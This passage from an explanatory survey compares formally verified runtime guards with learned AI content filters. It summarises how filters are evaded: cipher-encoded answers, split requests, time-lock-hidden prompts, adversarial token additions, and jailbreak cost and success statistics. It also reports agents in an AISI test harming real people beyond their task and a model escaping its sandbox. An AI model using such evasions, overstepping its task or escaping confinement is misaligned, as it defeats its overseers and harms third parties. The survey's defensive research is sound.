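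They also prove that if users can ask for answers in code, a filter that sees only the answer and enforces a rule about meaning has to permit everything or nothing. For example, a user could ask the model to move every letter three places along the alphabet, so that "poison" becomes "srlvrq". Anyone who knows the code can read the answer, so a rule about meaning has to treat the coded text like the original. Suppose the filter permits text A and forbids text B. The user could have told the model to use a code that swaps the two, so that A means B. The filter can't rule this out, so it must forbid A as well. The same reasoning applies to every other text.

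The proof assumes that the model can follow any code the user describes, and that the filter must never let a forbidden meaning through, however unlikely the code. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't cover filters that also read the question, and they don't consider filters that read the model's activations. Anthropic's newer classifiers read both. The result gives no reason to prefer learned filters, since it holds for any filter that sees only the output. It rules out perfect enforcement, but such a filter could still catch nearly all the violations that occur.

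Users can also get around a filter by splitting a forbidden request into harmless pieces and asking for each in a separate conversation. Glukhov and colleagues give the example of malicious software whose parts all have ordinary uses. In the extreme case, a user can extract a forbidden document one bit at a time from a model that answers only "yes" or "no". A guard that checks each answer separately would not detect this. The user does need to know which pieces to request and how they fit together, which an untrained attacker may not.

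### What a stricter rule costs

Supporters of formal guards can reply that the exact rule doesn't have to match the vague one, as long as it is stricter. Schneider's analysis supports this argument, because a monitor that enforces a stricter rule also enforces the looser one. However, the stricter rule may also forbid acceptable actions.

The email rule can be used to estimate how many acceptable actions a stricter rule would block. The guard could block all email to anyone off the approved list, without judging whether a message contains personal information. Suppose the assistant writes 1,000 emails, 200 of them to people off the list, and ten of those 200 contain personal information. The strict rule stops all ten but also blocks the other 190, which are acceptable. On average, a classifier with a miss rate of 5% and a false-block rate of 1% would block about two of those 190 and let through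 one leak in every 2,000 emails the assistant writes. A hospital might still choose the strict rule, but a sales team probably couldn't work with it.

An exact substitute isn't always stricter than the original rule, though. For the compensation rule, Hong and colleagues suggest blocking the compensation tools until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". A customer who writes "I want my money back for this delay" has asked explicitly, yet the tools would stay blocked. But if the agent brought up compensation itself and told the customer to type the word, the check would allow the payment even though the agent had broken the original rule.

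For text, Glukhov and colleagues describe an exact alternative in which the model may give only answers that people have approved in advance. Harmless answers can add up to something harmful, so the developer would also have to check combinations of answers, and the number of combinations grows very quickly. This could work for a clinic's appointment line, which needs few answers, but not for a general chatbot, which people use to get answers that nobody has written yet. The developer could instead ban the names of dangerous pathogens, but that would block most teaching about infectious disease, and an attacker could agree on other names with the model.

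## What can be proved about each kind of guard?

A proof about a formally specified guard shows that the system never leaves the safe set if the model, the limits on disturbances, the sensor readings and the timing are all as the engineers assumed. Nobody has a comparable proof for a learned filter, because harmful text has no exact definition. The filter's developers can at best put an upper limit on its miss rate, and that limit holds only if future violations resemble the ones in the test.

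### Following whole sets of states

A computer can check every state of the water tank because there are only 602. A car's position and speed vary continuously, so engineers have to reason about infinitely many states at once. Reachability analysis does this by calculating a set that contains every state the system could reach from a given set of starting states.

Suppose a car is travelling at between 19 and 21 m/s, and its brakes slow it at between 7 and 8 m/s². The shortest stopping distance is 19²/(2 × 8), or 22.6 metres, and the longest is 21²/(2 × 7), or 31.5 metres. These two calculations cover every combination of speed and braking in those ranges, so the car would stop before reaching a wall 35 metres away.

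For a longer manoeuvre, a program repeats the calculation at each control cycle. The exact set of reachable states soon has a complicated shape, so the program encloses it in a simpler one, such as a box. The box includes some states that the system can't reach, and the next step starts from the whole box, so the errors build up. Cutting the starting set into smaller pieces reduces the errors, but the number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With ten slices per variable, there are 10,000 pieces for four variables and a trillion for 12.

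Better shapes help a lot when the equations are linear. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) used zonotopes, the shapes made by stretching and shearing a box. They tracked seven simulated robots, with 28 variables in total, through a 12-step plan in about two milliseconds. They considered the same kind of calculation intractable for large nonlinear systems.

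### Barrier certificates

A barrier certificate proves that a particular backup controller keeps the system safe, without the need to trace the system's path. It is a function h that is positive in every permitted starting state, negative in every unsafe one, and unable to fall below zero while the backup controller is acting. Under that controller, the system therefore cannot move from a permitted starting state to an unsafe one. Ames and colleagues' control barrier functions instead restrict which commands a controller may use.

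Checking a proposed h takes algebra instead of simulation, but someone has to find it first. A common method is to search among polynomials. A polynomial of degree four has 70 coefficients if there are four state variables, 1,820 if there are 12 and more than 300,000 if there are 50. The number of coefficients grows much more slowly than the number of points in a grid, but there may be no suitable polynomial of the chosen degree.

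*A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (Damare, Roy and Smolka, 2022) uses the certificate both to prove that the backup is safe and to decide when to switch to it. The guard estimates h at the end of the next control cycle with a Taylor expansion, which predicts a function's value from its current value and rates of change. Suppose h is 3 and the untrusted controller's command would make it fall at 20 per second. Over a cycle of 0.1 seconds, it would fall by 2. If the rate can change by at most 100 per second, the estimate is off by at most ½ × 100 × 0.1², or 0.5. So h will be at least 0.5, and the guard allows the command. If h were 2, it could fall to −0.5, so the backup would take over.

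Damare and colleagues applied this to a microgrid (a small local electricity network) controlled by a neural network. A later paper, *A Barrier Certificate-Based Simplex Architecture for Systems With Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics*, extends the method to approximate models, as long as engineers can bound the error. In its experiments, the guard overruled an unsafe controller an average of only a few control cycles before a violation would have occurred, so the test isn't very conservative.

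### Checking each plan instead of the backup

Engineers often can't prove that a backup controller for a complicated machine is safe. Mehmood and colleagues' black-box Simplex architecture therefore uses a trusted checker to simulate each manoeuvre that an unverified backup controller proposes. Each plan begins with the untrusted main controller's command and must end in a condition the machine can maintain indefinitely. If a plan fails, or the check takes too long, the machine continues with the last plan that passed.

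Mehmood and colleagues prove that if the first stored plan is safe and the checker never accepts an unsafe one, the machine stays safe whatever the two controllers propose. This holds because the machine only follows plans that the checker has accepted. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the machine gets anything done, because a checker that rejected every plan would also satisfy it.

The method was tested on simulated F-16s that started around a circle and flew towards its centre. The backup plans came from neural networks that other researchers had trained to imitate ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. The checker required the aircraft to stay at least 1,500 feet apart.

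| Number of aircraft | Closest approach with the networks alone | Closest approach with the checker |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 feet | 1,602 feet |
| 4 | 5,342 feet | 1,600 feet |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 feet |

With four aircraft, the networks were safe without help, but they sent the aircraft on much wider detours than necessary.

The 15 aircraft have 240 state variables between them, far too many for reachability analysis, so the checker simulated a single future with no gusts or sensor errors. Either would erase a margin of half a foot. Speed is also a limitation, because the controllers choose a new course every two seconds. On a laptop, the simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft, so checking a one-minute plan for 15 aircraft, one after another, would take about 16 seconds. A late check keeps the aircraft on the old plan, which doesn't endanger them.

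### Proofs about ACAS X

Aircraft collision avoidance suits formal methods because the rule is unusually clear. The US Federal Aviation Administration developed ACAS X to prevent two aircraft from coming within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The version for airliners only advises the pilot to climb or descend, so it isn't strictly a guard, but like a guard it has to intervene in time without intervening too often.

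Its developers computed the advice from a Markov decision process rather than deriving it from the rule. The process gives the probabilities of the aircraft climbing, descending or turning, and sets a large penalty for a near collision and a small one for each alert. A computer used it to score every advisory at each point on a grid, and in flight the system looks up the scores in the resulting table. Because the method weighs safety against the nuisance of alerts, it does not guarantee that every piece of advice is safe.

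Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) set out to find where the collision avoidance table's advice is safe in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*. The larger of the table's two parts has over 38 million points, too many to verify one by one. For each advisory, the researchers worked out the positions from which following it always prevents a near collision. They proved these regions correct with a theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a proof, and then compared them with the table's advice.

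Suppose two aircraft are flying level and head-on at the same height, closing at 800 feet per second, and one pilot is told to climb at 1,500 feet per minute. Jeannin and colleagues assume that the pilot accelerates upwards at a quarter of gravity or more. That aircraft reaches the required rate after 3.1 seconds and has climbed 100 feet after about 5.6 seconds. By that time the aircraft are about 4,440 feet closer, and they must still be 500 feet apart. So the advice is safe if the other aircraft is at least 4,940 feet away when the climb begins. A pilot who flies level for five seconds before responding needs another 4,000 feet.

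The comparison showed that parts of the table were safe, and it found cases where following the advice could lead to a near collision. The researchers reported these cases to the ACAS X developers. The analysis rejected any advice that would be unsafe if the pilot followed it for ever, even if ACAS X would have corrected it in time, so not every mismatch is a fault. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) added regions that allow for such corrections.

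Both sets of proofs assume that the other aircraft flies in a straight line at constant speed. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021), in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, removed that assumption by treating the encounter as a game, much as a shield does. The other aircraft may manoeuvre freely within limits that are tight enough for the first aircraft to outmanoeuvre it. Cleaveland and colleagues prove that the first aircraft's pilot then always has a safe manoeuvre, but not that the ACAS X table recommends it.

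### From tables to neural networks

ACAS Xu uses five tables for its horizontal advice, one for each possible previous advisory. Each table covers nearly 90 million states and takes 944 megabytes, a lot for a drone's computer. Researchers therefore trained 45 small neural networks to imitate the tables, cutting the storage to about half a megabyte per table.

The networks are poor copies of the tables in the states that matter most, where the table advises a turn. Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, compared five of the networks with the tables. The networks agreed with the tables in 92% to 99% of states where the table advised no action, but in only 57% to 70% of states where it advised a turn. An average over all states would hide this problem, because most states need no action. Some of the disagreements may be minor,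 such as a weak left turn instead of a strong one.

Reluplex, a program that appeared in 2017, also made these networks the standard test for neural-network verification. Each neuron outputs zero if its input is negative and otherwise passes the input on. For any fixed choice of which neurons pass their inputs on, the network reduces to linear equations that a computer can solve. Six layers of 50 neurons allow up to 2³⁰⁰ such choices, so Reluplex considered a neuron's two cases separately only when it had to. It could prove, for instance, that a network never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

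Boniol and colleagues checked ten properties from the Reluplex work against the tables. Six held in every table to which they applied, and four failed in at least one. These failures are consistent with the Reluplex results, because the Reluplex researchers had verified the properties on only a few of the networks. But the failures make it unclear what the networks should do. A network that satisfies a property its table violates may be an improvement on the table or just an inaccurate copy of it. Boniol and colleagues leave open whether the table or the property should count as correct.

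They also show that the networks may be unnecessary. A binary decision diagram represents a table as a series of yes-or-no questions and stores any repeated part only once. Their diagrams take up 1.8 to 2.8 megabytes each and give exactly the same advice as the tables, and a program can check a property against all 90 million states. The diagrams store only the final advice, not the score of each option, so they can't yet handle encounters with several aircraft.

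### Neural-network controllers in 2026

Even a fully verified network can steer an aircraft into danger, because each turn changes the situation for the next decision. To rule this out, a tool has to analyse the network and the machine it controls together over many control cycles. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the eighth edition of a friendly competition for such tools, in which four tools tried 12 problems.

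| Problem | State variables | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Car keeping its distance from another | 6 | All four tools proved it safe, each in about three seconds or less |
| Robot driving round an obstacle, ordinary training | 4 | Two tools proved it safe, in about two and seven minutes |
| Drone holding its height for five seconds | 12 | One tool proved it in 33 seconds and another in 58 minutes; a third failed |
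| Spacecraft docking within a speed limit | 4 | No tool proved or disproved it |

The difficulty depends on more than the number of variables. In the docking problem, the spacecraft moves in a simple way, but its speed limit depends on its distance from the target, which makes the rule nonlinear. Training also matters. The tool that took seven minutes for the robot took two seconds when the network had been trained on sets of states instead of single states.

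One problem uses networks that imitate a version of ACAS X. An aircraft is descending towards another about 130 feet below, and it must keep more than 100 feet of vertical separation for ten seconds. If the pilot always responds with a middling acceleration, two of the four descent rates tested are safe. If the pilot always makes the worst permitted choice, only the slowest is safe. A problem about controlling a pendulum illustrates the premise about timing. Three tools proved that the controller works if it updates its command 20 times a second, while the fourth modelled continuous updates and found a violation.

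Sasaki and colleagues report essentially the same verdicts as in 2025, although one tool became much faster. None of the controllers has more than 1,000 neurons. The docking controller, with two layers of 256 neurons, has about 67,000 connections, while a language model used as a filter can have billions.

### What testing can show about a filter

Without a proof, developers have to rely on tests, which can't establish very low failure rates. The earlier figure of three billion failure-free flight hours comes from the formula e^(−λn), which gives the chance that a system with an average of λ failures per hour runs for n hours without one. If λ is one in a billion, that chance falls to 5% only after three billion hours, which is about 342,000 years for one machine, or 34 years for 10,000 machines running continuously. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours.

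Developers can test a filter much faster than an aircraft, but attackers can also try it many times. To show with 95% confidence that a filter misses fewer than 1% of violations, developers need to see it catch about 300 in a row. But a 1% miss rate adds up, just as a shield's 1% risks did: over 100 independent attempts, the filter has a 63% chance of letting at least one through. Keeping that chance below 5% requires a miss rate of about 0.05%, and confirming that rate takes about 5,800 violations without a miss. Real attempts aren't independent, since someone who finds a disguise that works will use it again.

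### A certificate for the threshold

Ray uses a statistical method called conformal calibration to set a filter's threshold so that its miss rate has a guaranteed upper limit. Suppose a developer has 99 examples of violating proposals and wants to miss at most 5% of future ones. The filter scores the examples, and the developer sets the threshold at the fifth-lowest score. A new violation gets through only if it scores below that, which would put it among the lowest five of the 100. If it comes from the same source as the examples, it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so the chance of missing it is at most 5%. This guarantee doesn't depend on how the filter works or how good it is.

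To set the threshold with n examples and a target of τ, the developer multiplies n + 1 by τ, rounds down, and counts that many places up from the lowest score. With 18 examples and a target of 5%, this gives 0.95, which rounds down to zero. No threshold is then low enough to justify the guarantee, so the filter has to block everything.

At a 5% target for missed violations, all 23 of the language models that Ray tested as judges had to block every instruction. The benchmark had only 35 violating instructions, and Ray used half of them to set the threshold and the other half to test it. Setting a threshold for a 5% target requires at least 19 violating instructions, so even a perfect judge would have had to block everything. At a 10% target, one of the better judges, Gemma-2-9B, missed about 1% of violations but blocked 78% of acceptable instructions.

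The number of examples determines which targets are possible. A better judge can meet a possible target while blocking fewer acceptable actions. On a separate set of 60 proposed actions, models with seven billion and 32 billion parameters met the 10% target while blocking only 3% and 4% of acceptable actions, respectively. A model with half a billion parameters could meet it only by blocking every action.

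Long tasks require far more examples. If an agent takes 20 steps and the developer wants at most a 5% chance of any violation, the simplest method splits the 5% evenly, allowing 0.25% per step, which requires at least 399 examples. Calibrating on whole tasks avoids this split but requires complete recorded tasks that resemble the ones in use. With either method, the guarantee is an average over possible sets of examples, so an unlucky set can produce a threshold that misses more violations than the target allows. The guarantee also no longer holds if an attacker changes what violations look like.

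### When blocking changes what comes next

After a guard blocks an action, an agent may give up, try something harmless or try something worse. Ray proves that a developer can't, in general, predict a guard's performance from test scores and records of unguarded runs. In the proof, two systems behave identically until a guard blocks their first action. One then stops safely, while the other may propose a new violation.

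Ray measured the effect by running an agent on 949 tasks in which it faced attacks, first without a guard and then with each of two judges.

| Guard | Successful attacks | Tasks completed | Proposed actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 (4.7%) | 25.4% | None |
| Judge with 3 billion parameters | 4 (0.4%) | 18.0% | 78% |
| Judge with 7 billion parameters | 30 (3.2%) | 24.3% | 12% |

The smaller judge prevented most of the attacks, but largely by blocking nearly everything. The larger judge's improvement could be due to chance. In a further comparison on 389 matched tasks, 29 attacks succeeded only without the larger judge and 22 succeeded only with it. For the smaller judge, the numbers were 34 and 5. Developers who want to know how a guard performs therefore have to run the agent with it in place.

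### A certificate from an agent's logs

*Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) describes how to build a shield for software agents without knowing how likely each outcome of an action is. Engineers first choose a few yes-or-no facts that describe the situation, such as whether the agent is in a protected folder and whether it has confirmation. They also sort the agent's possible actions into types, one of which hands control to a person. A program then uses the logs of earlier runs to count what happened after each type of action in each situation.

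Since the counts give only estimates, the program puts a margin around them:

β = √((2/n) × ln((2ᵏ − 2)R/δ)).

Here n is the number of recorded uses, k is the number of possible outcomes, R is the number of combinations of situation and action, and δ is the acceptable chance that the certificate is wrong. With 4,000 uses, two outcomes, 96 combinations and δ = 5%, β is 0.064, and each probability is within about 3.2 percentage points of its estimate. With 100 uses, the margin is about 20 points.

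The program then calculates the highest possible risk of harm within a set number of steps. It assumes that the agent always picks the most dangerous permitted action and that every probability takes the worst value within its margin. Next, it forbids actions one at a time until the risk is within the developer's limit. As with Simplex, the argument doesn't depend on the agent, so a developer can replace the language model without recalculating anything.

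How the program treats actions that never appear in the logs is crucial. Baheri and Wei logged 4,000 runs of a well-behaved agent in a simulated file system, and none included the sequences of actions that cause harm. A simpler shield took the estimates as exact, so it certified a risk of zero and forbade nothing. An adversarial agent then did harm in every trial. Their own shield assumes the worst case for anything it has too little data on. It forbade only about 4% of the combinations, and the adversary did no harm.

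The same shield then guarded a scripted agent and six language-model agents for 150 runs each, some with malicious instructions hidden in a file. Without the shield, between zero and 85% of each agent's runs ended in harm. None of the 1,050 shielded runs did. The largest model completed 55% of its tasks with or without the shield, because the shield blocked only the deletions that the attacker had requested. A smaller model's completion rate rose from 3% to 39%. It had been changing permissions before getting confirmation, and when the shield blocked those changes, the model asked for confirmation.

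However, the certificate depends on how well the engineers describe the situation. The facts they choose must include everything in the agent's history that affects what happens next, and they must list every possible outcome of each action and recognise every harmful action. Baheri and Wei offer a statistical test for missing facts, but passing it doesn't prove that nothing is missing. When they deliberately left out whether the agent had confirmation, the test raised an alarm in four of the seven cases it could check.

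### Is guaranteed safe AI achievable?

Dalrymple and colleagues want guarantees of this kind for AI systems in general, while critics such as Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds reply that the model and the specification are the hard part. Simple arithmetic supports the critics. The chance of harm is at most the chance that the model or the specification is wrong, plus the chance of harm if both are right. If a verifier proves that the chance of harm when both are right is below one in a billion, but there is a 1% chance that the model omits something important, the overall chance of harm could still be as high as about 1%. A better proof would hardly lower that bound. Engineers could test the model against reality, but they would face the same limits as the developers of a filter.

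The work on ACAS X also supports the critics. Few safety rules are clearer than "stay 500 feet apart", yet the first proofs assumed that other aircraft never turn, and researchers still disagree with advice in the system's tables. Faster verification tools would help with the drone in the ARCH competition, but someone must still decide what a collision-avoidance system should recommend.

An inaccurate model can still be useful if it errs on the side of caution. Cleaveland and colleagues allowed for every manoeuvre the other pilot could make within certain limits, instead of predicting which one the pilot would choose. Baheri and Wei's shield treats previously unseen actions as dangerous. This caution makes a guard block more, but it reduces how much the engineers have to know. Written assumptions are also easier to criticise than a classifier's weights, so later researchers could find the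 assumption about straight flight and replace it.

The critics' case is strongest when the output is text. A guard that uses a cautious model of a file system can forbid 4% of actions and still leave the agent able to work. But a cautious model of what readers might do with a chemistry answer would have to include almost any use, so a guard that relied on it would block most chemistry answers.

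## How does each kind of guard fare against an attacker?

An attacker looks for the cases that a guard gets wrong, so a learned filter's error rates on ordinary data don't show how it will perform under attack. Suppose a filter misses 1% of the violations in a test, and one reusable disguise accounts for most of those misses. An attacker who finds the disguise can get nearly every request through. A proof about a formally specified guard covers hostile proposals too, but an attacker can still feed the guard false information, do harm that the rule permits, or bypass the guard.

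### How much an attack can add to the risk

An attacker who disguises violations voids the guarantee from conformal calibration, but Ray proves a limit on the damage. The attacker in the proof knows how the judge scores actions and where the threshold is. They can change what the judge reads, up to a fixed amount such as 16 tokens, but the action itself stays the same. Then

risk ≤ δ + H × η.

- δ is the chance of any violation during a task that the developer accepted when setting the threshold.
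- H is the number of steps in the task.
- η is the most that the attacker can add to the chance of a miss at a single step, whatever the threshold.

The formula comes from adding up the chance of a miss at each step. The attacker can raise that chance from δ/H to δ/H + η, which gives a total of δ + Hη over H steps. In the earlier example of 20 steps and a 5% target, δ/H is 0.25%. If the attacker can add one percentage point per step, the limit on the total risk rises from 5% to 25%. If every step were an independent attempt at a violation, the true risk would be about 22%, so the limit is only slightly pessimistic.

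Ray then tested how far a small change could shift the scores of real judges. For each of the benchmark's 35 harmful instructions, Ray added the same 16 tokens to the text the judges read. Miss rates rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of the 11 judges, and the results for the other three were inconclusive. An increase of 20 points at each of 20 steps would raise the limit to 405%, which guarantees nothing. Ray chose one threshold and one addition in advance, but a real attacker could try many additions and keep the best.

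A developer can restore the guarantee by setting a stricter target of δ/H − η for each step, but only if η is smaller than δ/H. In the 20-step example, η would have to be below 0.25 percentage points. If η were 0.1 percentage points, the target would fall from 0.25% to 0.15%, and the developer would need at least 666 examples of violations instead of 399. The filter would also block acceptable actions more often.

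Establishing η is harder, because the developer needs an upper limit on what any attacker could achieve, and testing only shows what particular attacks achieved. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁸⁰ possible additions of 16 tokens, too many to test. There may also be no good threshold. In some of Ray's tests, the disguised violations scored about the same as acceptable actions, so a filter strict enough to catch them all would have blocked nearly everything.

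### Instructions that a filter can't find

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some language models, no fast filter can pick out the harmful prompts. The proof relies on cryptographic time-lock puzzles, which hide a message until someone has done a set amount of computation. A puzzle is quick to make but slow to solve, and extra computers don't speed this up because each step needs the result of the one before.

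Solving the usual puzzle means squaring a number many times and keeping only the remainder after division by N, the product of two secret primes. For example, if N is 77 and the starting number is 2, ten squarings give 16. Those ten squarings raise 2 to the power 1,024. Someone who knows that 77 is 7 × 11 can instead divide the exponent 1,024 by 6 × 10, keep the remainder, 4, and calculate 2⁴, which is 16. Real puzzles use an N with hundreds of digits and far more squarings.

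In the proof, a hostile prompt contains a harmful instruction inside such a puzzle but looks like an ordinary prompt. The model has time to solve the puzzle and follow the instruction. A filter that runs much faster than the model can't solve the puzzle, so it can't distinguish the prompt from a harmless one. The result depends on the widely held but unproved assumption that nobody can speed up the squaring without knowing the primes.

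In a related result, Ball and colleagues prove that if the model shares a secret key with the attacker, even a filter that runs for much longer can't detect the hostile prompts. This result needs only a weaker cryptographic assumption. They also prove that a filter can't distinguish some harmful answers from safe ones, even if it has more computing power than the model and reads the question, which the filters in Glukhov and colleagues' theorem don't do.

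Ball and colleagues' theorems rule out a method of building external filters that works for every possible model, but they don't show that a filter on an existing chatbot must fail. The researchers construct the model for the prompt result themselves and acknowledge that its behaviour may be contrived. For the result about answers, they also construct the measure of harm. The theorems don't apply to filters that read the model's activations, as Anthropic's probe does, and they don't estimate how often a real filter would miss something. The conclusion that external filters cannot achieve safety is therefore too strong as a description of current products. The theorems matter most to a company that puts a filter around a model it has no reason to trust.

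The proof about prompts does identify a practical weakness in filters that use less compute than the model they guard, because they are also less capable. Developers could close the gap with a filter as capable as the model. Ball and colleagues point out that the developers would then have to explain why anyone should trust the filter, and why they don't use it in place of the model.

### Hours, dollars and attempts

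Independent testers usually attack a complete system, so their results reflect the model's own refusals as well as its filters. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, works with leading companies to test their safeguards. In December 2025, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* reported that its testers had found a universal jailbreak for every system they tried. The answers they obtained were almost as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

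The effort needed to break a model varied widely. In tests on biological misuse of two models released six months apart, an expert broke the earlier one in ten minutes with a publicly known method, while the later one took more than seven hours and required a new method. AISI's figure of a 40-fold increase compares these two models and is not an industry average. The improvement also varied by type of content. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, who leads an AISI red team, puts the time needed at five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. Davies credits the gains to engineering investment, not to smarter models. In a public competition that UK AISI analysed, models' scores on a science test explained only about 10% of the variation in how well they resisted attacks.

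UK AISI's testers can have advantages that an ordinary attacker lacks. OpenAI gave them prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models with some guardrails removed, and access to its safety monitors' reasoning. It also switched off some protections so they could test others separately. An equally skilled outsider would probably need longer, and a novice much longer. However, automation can replace some of that skill. In February 2026, AISI published an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

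FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in California, measures the cost of an attack in dollars. In July 2026, Timm, Struppek and colleagues tried the same attacks on four leading models (*AI Security Leaderboard*). They tested 1,000 random combinations of known methods, out of more than 100 million possible, and 500 combinations that experts had put together. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five domains, such as chemical weapons or hacking.

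| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

The cost estimates are for an attacker who has FAR.AI's tools. For the two stronger models, the $14,000 is a statistical lower limit, because the testers found no universal jailbreak whose cost they could measure. Finding none in 1,000 random attacks suggests, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 0.3% of the combinations are universal jailbreaks. With 100 million combinations, there could still be up to about 300,000 for an attacker to find.

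Experts mostly succeeded where random search already had. Across the two weaker models and the five domains, the two methods' success rates had a correlation of 0.93. A developer can therefore use cheap random tests to find where a skilled attacker is likely to get through. Fixing one domain may not help with the others, though. Experts found ten universal jailbreaks for biological weapons in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5, but the newer model did no better in the other four domains.

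Timm and colleagues left out the often more powerful attacks that adjust to the model's responses. This may explain why they found no universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5, while AISI's experts did. AISI's jailbreak worked on every malicious hacking request that OpenAI had supplied for the test, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. OpenAI may also have changed its safeguards between the two tests. In May 2026, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that AISI had broken the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours and obtained hacking advice. This may have been the same AISI test.

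It's hard to separate the filters' contribution from the model's. On OpenAI's own set of hacking jailbreaks, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of requests, and the later Astra model refused 91.5%. GPT-5.6 also had classifiers that read its activations. The model alone would have complied with many of OpenAI's jailbreaks, so those classifiers probably account for much of its result on FAR.AI's leaderboard, although the two sets of attacks differed.

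The more recent *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the testing company Gray Swan, reports the chance that a single attempt succeeds. For requests about biological weapons, this was 2.9% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% for Gemini 4 Neon, both released in November 2026. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in 24 attempts on the first model and 11 on the second. However, one success is much less useful than a universal jailbreak.

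Gray Swan also held a public contest that month, in which 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models. About 2.8% of the messages broke a model's safeguards, with rates from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Only 1,179 participants succeeded, but they averaged 133 breaks each, as one would expect if people reuse attacks that work.

*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* points out that there is still no agreed way to compare safeguards, and that results measured in hours of expert time, dollars and success rates per attempt aren't interchangeable. In a case study UK AISI published in November 2026, the choice of attack alone could make tests of AI monitors misleading.

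### False facts and false readings

Persuasion has no effect on a correct rule check. Ray's proof about the daily cap on transfers holds even if an attacker dictates every proposal through hidden instructions.

But the proof assumes that the recipient, the date and the record of earlier payments are correct. If an attacker can alter any of these, a forbidden payment can pass a guard that works as its designers intended. Ray therefore recommends that developers state which metadata their guard trusts. A sensible test is that neither the agent nor anyone whose text it reads can change the information. A date from the system clock or an identity from a login passes this test. The identifier that the airline agent supplies fails, because an instruction hidden in an email could make the agent change it.

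A vehicle's guard depends on its sensors. Security researchers have made lidar, which measures distance with laser light, report objects that weren't there and miss objects that were. They have also fed false positions to satellite-navigation receivers. In the earlier example of two cars at 20 m/s, the minimum safe distance was 40.4 metres. Suppose an attacker adds ten metres to the distance the rear car measures. When the true gap is 35 metres, the guard reads 45 and doesn't intervene. If the front car then brakes at 8 m/s², the rear car reacts too late and, braking at 4 m/s², hits it. The safety proof is still valid, but the guard applied it to a false distance.

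Engineers can allow for false readings much as Ray's stricter target allows for disguises. If they know a reading can't be more than ten metres too long, they can add ten metres to the safe distance. In the example, this would reduce the lane's capacity from about 1,590 cars an hour to about 1,300. But they need to know how far an attacker can distort a reading, and the accuracy figures in a sensor's specification cover only ordinary errors.

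A second sensor of a different type makes the attack harder. If the guard uses the shorter of the two distances, an attacker has to lengthen both readings to hide a danger. However, shortening either one is enough to make the car brake for no reason, which could cause a rear-end crash. With three sensors, the guard can use the middle reading. If the attacker controls only one sensor, the middle reading always lies between the two untampered ones, so the attacker can't move it far in either direction.

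### Permitted harm and unguarded paths

An attacker who can't break a rule may still be able to do harm within it. If payments are capped at $500 per recipient per day, an attacker who controls the assistant and has 100 accounts could take $50,000 in a day without making a forbidden payment. A second cap on the daily total would prevent this, and it is simple enough for a program to check in advance. But someone has to think of it, and it would block legitimate payments on a busy day.

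AISI had a similar problem with its own tests, though no outside attacker was involved. In August 2026, it reported that AI agents in a hacking test had gone beyond their task and taken sustained action against real people. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the testers had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. In a small number of runs, the agents used that access to do harm. A rule that permits internet connections doesn't distinguish between an agent looking something up and an agent attacking someone. AISI paused its riskiest tests, then tightened the limits on internet access and began monitoring the tests as they ran.

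A guard also has no effect on actions that don't pass through it. A sandbox is a guard made of coded restrictions that confine a program to one part of a computer. One leading developer has disclosed that an experimental model combined several software flaws to escape from its sandbox, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). A proof could rule out such flaws in the software it covers, but not in the hardware or in the unverified programs around that software. Learned filters have the same weakness, because once a developer releases a model's weights, users can run the model on their own computers and switch off any separate filter.

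Formally specified guards seem to have no equivalent of FAR.AI's leaderboard, so nobody can directly compare how hard the two kinds are to defeat. A lack of reported attacks on a formal guard may only mean that few people have tried.

### What the attacker has to do

An attacker gets past a learned filter mainly by searching for a method that works. Failed attempts can expose the attacker, because the developer can log every block and close accounts that trigger too many. But a successful method is easy to copy, and it can work for anyone with an account until the developer fixes the weakness. An attacker who can't beat one company's filter can also try another company's model, which may be just as capable in the subject.

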